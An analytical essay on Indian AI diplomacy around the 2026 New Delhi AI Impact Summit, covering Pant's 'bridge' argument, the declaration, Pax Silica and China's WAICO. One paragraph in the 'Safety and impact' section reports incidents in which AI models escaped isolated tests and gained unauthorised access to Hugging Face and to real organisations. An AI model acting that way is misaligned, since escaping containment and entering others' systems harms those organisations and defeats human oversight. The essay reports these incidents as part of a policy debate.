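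Pant's NDTV article supports a partnership with France and other democracies better than it supports a bridge between Washington and Beijing. He divides the world into democracies that stress transparency and rights and authoritarian governments that use AI for control. He says India needs "like-minded countries" for access to frontier technology, and he wants a middle path "anchored in democratic accountability". On those terms, India could borrow some of China's methods, such as state coordination of industry, but it couldn't stand halfway between the two systems. Pant also says India's alignments will remain "issue-based", which leaves room to work with China on particular subjects, though that is a smaller ambition than acting as a bridge.

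Pant's treatment of risk is also inconsistent. In the Telegraph he applied the phrase "abstract anxieties" to safety in general, though he may have been thinking only of human extinction. Yet on NDTV he warns of concrete risks, saying that the militarisation of machine learning is already under way and that AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation weaken trust in institutions.

### Safety and impact

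Events later in 2026 made the phrase harder to defend. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, Mithun MK (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

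India can be exposed to such failures without building a frontier model. Developers of small AI often start from open models downloaded from platforms like Hugging Face, and the Economic Survey wants India to build on open systems. A frontier model that breaks into a shared platform could therefore harm the projects Pant recommends. Singh and colleagues cite a broader warning from Carnegie scholars that India and some other countries risk suffering AI's harms while getting few of its benefits.

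MK doubts predictions of extinction and doesn't want governments to base policy on one researcher's worst case. He proposes a temporary, verifiable pause in frontier development, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed thresholds that would trigger more testing or a halt. He argues that India should demand a say for countries without frontier laboratories before the disruption reaches them. Other Indian commentary that autumn made similar arguments. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to set an example for emerging economies by shaping AI safety, and Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), whose title uses the Indian term for non-violence, said India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence".

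Defenders of Pant's emphasis can reply that India has more pressing problems. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India was not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so its more immediate concern was wider adoption and the consequences. Amitabh Kant, who was India's chief negotiator at the G20, takes a similar view in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. He would rather India use AI in health, education, manufacturing and cities than try to build the biggest models.

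This reply is persuasive largely because of the risk to jobs. The Economic Survey warns that rapid deployment could displace workers faster than India's economy can absorb them, and that foreign firms may no longer need Indian companies for much of their IT work. Slow adoption could also hurt India by leaving its firms stuck at low productivity. Indian ministers have to deal with these problems even if developers never lose control of a frontier model.

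That is a good reason for India to spend most of its limited AI budget on adoption, but a weaker reason to leave frontier safety to others. Asking for independent evaluators or a seat in talks on thresholds costs far less than training a large model. India had also kept "Safe and Trusted AI" among the summit's seven themes, so its programme didn't require the choice between safety and impact that Pant's wording suggests. His argument for co-authorship is especially strong for frontier models, because many Indians will use them while their government has little control over how foreign companies build them.

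## After New Delhi: how far events bear out the bridge argument

Pant wrote during the New Delhi summit that its importance would depend on "sustained follow-through". He seems not to have written about AI governance since, so he has probably not applied that test to the summit's declaration or to the AI organisation that China founded in July. In July 2026, the latest entry on ThePrint's *Posts by Harsh V. Pant*, a list of his articles for the Indian news site, dated from the day before his two summit articles, and none of the ten most recent was about AI.

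### The New Delhi Declaration

The New Delhi Declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026). News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. More joined later, and Singh and colleagues counted 92 countries by April, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. No earlier text in the series had such broad support. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused the Paris text, endorsed this one, as did China and Russia.

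*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), an early copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 of the countries. About half are in the Global South. Twelve are African, compared with seven in Paris and three at Bletchley, although Nigeria and South Africa are not listed.

The governments' endorsement commits them to very little. The text has a section for each of the summit's seven working groups, and in most sections the governments "take note of" or "recognize" a tool or a set of principles, nearly always adding that it is voluntary. They set no deadlines, promised no money and created no body to check progress.

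The drafters also changed some of the wording. The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Singh and colleagues point out that the word "safety" is missing from the declaration, as are "inclusion", "developing countries" and "Global South". American officials had disliked the references to inclusivity in Paris, so India probably dropped "inclusion" to get the United States to sign. The signatories in Paris had made reducing digital divides their first priority, whereas those in New Delhi made a similar but milder statement, recognising the importance of affordable access to AI for all countries.

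India still got Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text, a year after India and France had failed to persuade Washington. Singh and colleagues see this as a success in balancing divergent approaches to AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) offers a narrower reading, that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance. On that reading, India found the small area where the two powers already agreed, which is useful for a host to do but falls short of brokering a compromise.

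### Tools, projects and pledges

Several of the summit's results were meant to help countries share AI. One was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources. It had 25 endorsers by April, about a quarter as many as endorsed the declaration.

The Global AI Impact Commons is more practical. It is a repository of AI projects that have already helped farmers, patients, students or other users. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy it. A health ministry could use it to rule out a system it can't afford before paying for a trial.

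Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, which helped to build the Commons, warn that checking new entries and updating old ones requires a permanent institution and steady funding, neither of which the declaration provides. They also suggest adding failed projects, which might be more useful to a cautious ministry than another success story.

Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages and cultures. The language promise benefits poorer countries, many of which lack the means to test frontier models themselves, but it is also voluntary.

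Projects between Southern countries are the best evidence for Pant's argument, since he hoped for this kind of cooperation. India, Italy and Kenya launched a joint effort to spread "sovereign AI" (systems under a country's own control) in Africa. Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, reported in October that countries like Ethiopia were adapting parts of MahaVISTAAR, a service that gives farming advice in the Indian state of Maharashtra. This work and the African trials of the Indian courtroom tool Adalat AI suggest that Indian systems can work abroad. But they are still being piloted and adapted, and it is too early to say how many people they will reach.

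The investment pledges were far larger, but they have less to do with the South. Singh and colleagues put the total at over $200 billion. *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026), a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, puts infrastructure pledges alone above $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of either figure. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035. These pledges are not binding, and the money is mainly for data centres in India. By comparison, companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025 alone, according to ORF Middle East (2026), written by colleagues of Pant's. They find that investment and computing power have become more concentrated in a few places, even as people across the Global South have adopted AI products.

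### Chips and computing power

Pant named India's modest computing capacity and its dependence on foreign chips as limits on its ambitions. The capacity is growing quickly.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Graphics processors in the national programme before the summit | 38,000 |
| Further processors announced around the summit | About 20,000 |
| Government target for the end of 2026 | 100,000 |
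| Data-centre capacity in 2020 | 375 megawatts |
| Data-centre capacity in 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts |
| Projected data-centre capacity in 2030 | 9,000 megawatts |

Even with the additional processors, the government would need about 42,000 more to reach its target. India generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has only 3 per cent of its data centres, according to Singh and colleagues.

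The dependence is harder to change. During the summit, G42, a technology group owned by the Emirati state, agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India, capable of eight billion billion calculations a second. The two sides formalised the deal when Modi visited Abu Dhabi in May, so this is one promise with some follow-through. Joshi (2026) explains in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that the money is Emirati and the chips are American, but Indian rules will govern the machine and the data must stay in India. Joshi thinks most countries cannot achieve complete sovereignty and should aim to manage their dependence.

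That is sensible advice, but a supplier can still cut a customer off. The Brussels think tank Bruegel's page on the scholar Soumitra Dutta lists an article on a sudden suspension of Anthropic's most powerful models for people outside the United States. Another of his articles there argues that India's best defence against a cut-off is a coalition it should help lead. This gives India a self-interested reason to organise other countries, which may last longer than a summit theme.

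Singh and colleagues suggest that India could also gain bargaining power by packaging and testing central processors, the general-purpose chips that AI data centres increasingly need alongside graphics processors. This work is less demanding than making the most advanced AI chips, and it would make other countries depend on Indian hardware, which they now have little reason to fear losing.

### India as a voice for the South

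The institute Research ICT Africa gave the summit a mixed review in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. It accepts that the declaration won support from a more representative group of countries than its predecessors did. But it calls the commitments on governance "minimal and operationally thin", and it regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition in New Delhi. In Paris, 91 partners had joined a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI. The institute also wants AI safety work to deal with harms already common in its region, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns and damage to elections, neither of which the declaration mentions.

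Mishra (2026) argues in the 9DASHLINE article *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* that India had a chance to champion a fairer system but settled for investment and "a seat at the global power table". Mishra contrasts India with Brazil, which wants rules based on rights and clearer duties for large technology companies. The two countries signed a joint agreement at the summit, but Mishra sees India as closer to the United States on regulation. Mishra also doubts that India's digital public infrastructure is a real alternative, since apps from Google and Walmart dominate the country's payment system.

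The AI Now Institute made the same point about payments a month before the summit. It warned that India's "third way" could turn the country into a place where foreign companies adapt their models and find users, while control stays elsewhere. It also criticised automated welfare systems that have shut people out of benefits with little accountability, which matters to any government thinking of copying the Indian model.

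AI Now adds that India sells software platforms to other Southern countries, and that several of those countries want to lead on AI and attract investment themselves. So India has commercial interests when it bargains for the South. Few negotiators are disinterested, so this doesn't disqualify India, but it gives smaller countries a reason to want a say in what India asks for.

Mishra's complaint that the declaration is non-binding is correct but not decisive, because the United States would almost certainly not have signed one with binding duties. The complaint about private companies is more serious. India can rely on Google and still press it for better terms for Kenya, but apart from the promise on language testing, the summit's results show little sign that India did so. The largest deals brought money and machines to India itself.

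India's defenders judge the summit by a different standard. Singh and colleagues argue that it proved a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major international discussion of technology and win broad agreement to them. They expect later hosts, beginning with Switzerland in 2027, to find it hard to drop the subject of development. Nachiappan thinks the summit strengthened India's claim to bring Southern countries together. In this reading, India wanted to influence norms without accepting a binding global regime, so it intended the text to be voluntary.

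But Nachiappan also set a condition similar to Pant's. The brief, dated 23 February, treats the declaration as unfinished and advises India to publish it with a timetable for carrying it out. Nachiappan warned that without a concrete plan, people might remember the summit "more for signalling than delivering". The declaration has no timetable. India has a strong record as a convenor but has yet to show that it can turn a meeting into commitments that other Southern countries can rely on.

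### Pax Silica

The summit's last day made it harder to see India as a bridge between the United States and China. India signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration mainly about semiconductors (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Mishra says it is meant to counter China's dominance in the minerals needed for digital technology. India and the United States also issued a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. According to Nachiappan, the two agreements tied AI governance to chip supply chains, critical minerals, data-centre investment and joint research.

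Desai (2026), in *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework*, describes the change as a move from "cautious equidistance to selective technological alignment". That description fits Pant's NDTV article fairly well, since he called there for working with like-minded partners, though he also warned against being locked into "hardened technological blocs". It fits his Telegraph article less well, because there he placed India between the American and Chinese models.

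Signing was a reasonable choice for India. China could not easily replace American chip designs, and India gains little from keeping an equal distance from both countries if that leaves it without processors. The American view of sovereignty also suits India's position. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, urged each country to pursue "a sovereign AI capability". As Brookings noted, the American message was that partners could build this capability with American chips, cloud services and models. India has largely accepted that offer, which makes it a poor candidate to mediate between the United States and China.

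### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China, meanwhile, built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). India's World traces it to a 2023 Chinese initiative that promised to balance innovation with safety and take account of emerging economies. A plan to supply developing countries with AI infrastructure and expertise followed in 2024. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside a thirteen-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) reported that 29 countries from the Global South signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

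India did not sign, and it had probably decided not to long before. Ahead of a regional summit in China in 2025, Outlook Business, citing the Economic Times, reported in *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* that India would support dialogue on AI but would not join Beijing's organisation.

The decision has Indian critics. In *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, Manoj P V of the Centre for Public Policy Research argues that India risks isolation. Many members of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had joined WAICO. Manoj suggests that India may have stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments. Kapoor and Saad describe a dilemma for countries like India that have yet to develop sovereign AI and are wary of depending on others. They expect that many developing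 countries with little AI capacity may turn to China.

India joined Pax Silica, the American arrangement, but stayed out of WAICO, the Chinese one. Staying out of WAICO would not by itself rule India out as a go-between, since mediators often belong to neither side's organisations. But with India having joined only one side, officials in Beijing are unlikely to think that it stands midway between them and Washington, even though Pax Silica concerns supply chains and WAICO is a general organisation for AI cooperation. The only good evidence for this bridge remains China's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration, which required nothing of China.

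WAICO also challenges India's standing in the South. China offered developing countries an organisation with a founding agreement and a headquarters, and 29 governments took it up within a year of the proposal. India's voluntary charter had 25 endorsers two months after the summit, some of them international organisations. The numbers are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that Southern governments want something more solid than a declaration, and China was quicker to supply it.

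But those governments don't have to choose between the two. Ethiopia endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and is adapting Indian farm technology, but it also signed the WAICO agreement. India can remain useful to countries like Ethiopia as long as it doesn't expect exclusive loyalty.

### Geneva, BRICS and New York

In July, India took its case to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a forum open to every member state as well as companies and other groups. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) had argued in March that this meeting would decide whether New Delhi's principles became enforceable standards. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, called the dialogue "a deciding forum" and said the UN was the right place to seek consensus, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).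 He added that the Global South could take part meaningfully only after closing its capacity gaps.

The minister also said that AI governance must preserve human oversight and uphold human rights, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. The summit's declaration mentions neither. To its credit, India was asking for more in Geneva than it had persuaded governments to sign in New Delhi, but the minister was generous about what the summit had achieved. As IANS reported the speech, he proposed no standard that would make the principles enforceable.

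India hosted the September summit of BRICS, a group that includes China and several WAICO members. The summit's results on AI are hard to establish. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) describes a "New Delhi Declaration" from the summit, covering access to AI resources, secure systems, human skills and economic growth. But the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, referred in his own post only to "the New Delhi Declaration", and those four points closely match February's AI declaration. The article is weak evidence of a new agreement, because IANS may have confused the two declarations or the BRICS leaders may have repeated the earlier language.

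Jaishankar spoke about AI several times at the United Nations in New York later that month. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported that he chaired a meeting of Global South countries and told them that AI must not create new divides. Other leaders were calling for stronger international oversight of frontier models, while Jaishankar, according to Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion'* (2026), asked for a larger place for the Global South and a human-centred approach. His request is close to Pant's demand that India help to write the rules, and India was at least making it in a discussion of frontier AI.

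Jaishankar gave his fullest statement to the General Assembly on 26 September. "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," he said, meaning that countries should choose which AI models to develop and how to use them. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. Nearly every government, including the American one, can accept the principle of national choice. But it fits poorly with co-authorship, because a country that puts national choice first has less to say about the rules everyone should share. The principle also helps a country without chips or engineers only if someone else supplies them.

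Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, was more specific in the same debate, saying that developing countries must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He objected to a future in which they host data centres and supply the water, energy and land, while others make the decisions and collect most of the profits. India is now inviting foreign companies to build data centres on a very large scale, and Singh and colleagues found that developers there can build them without a comprehensive environmental assessment.
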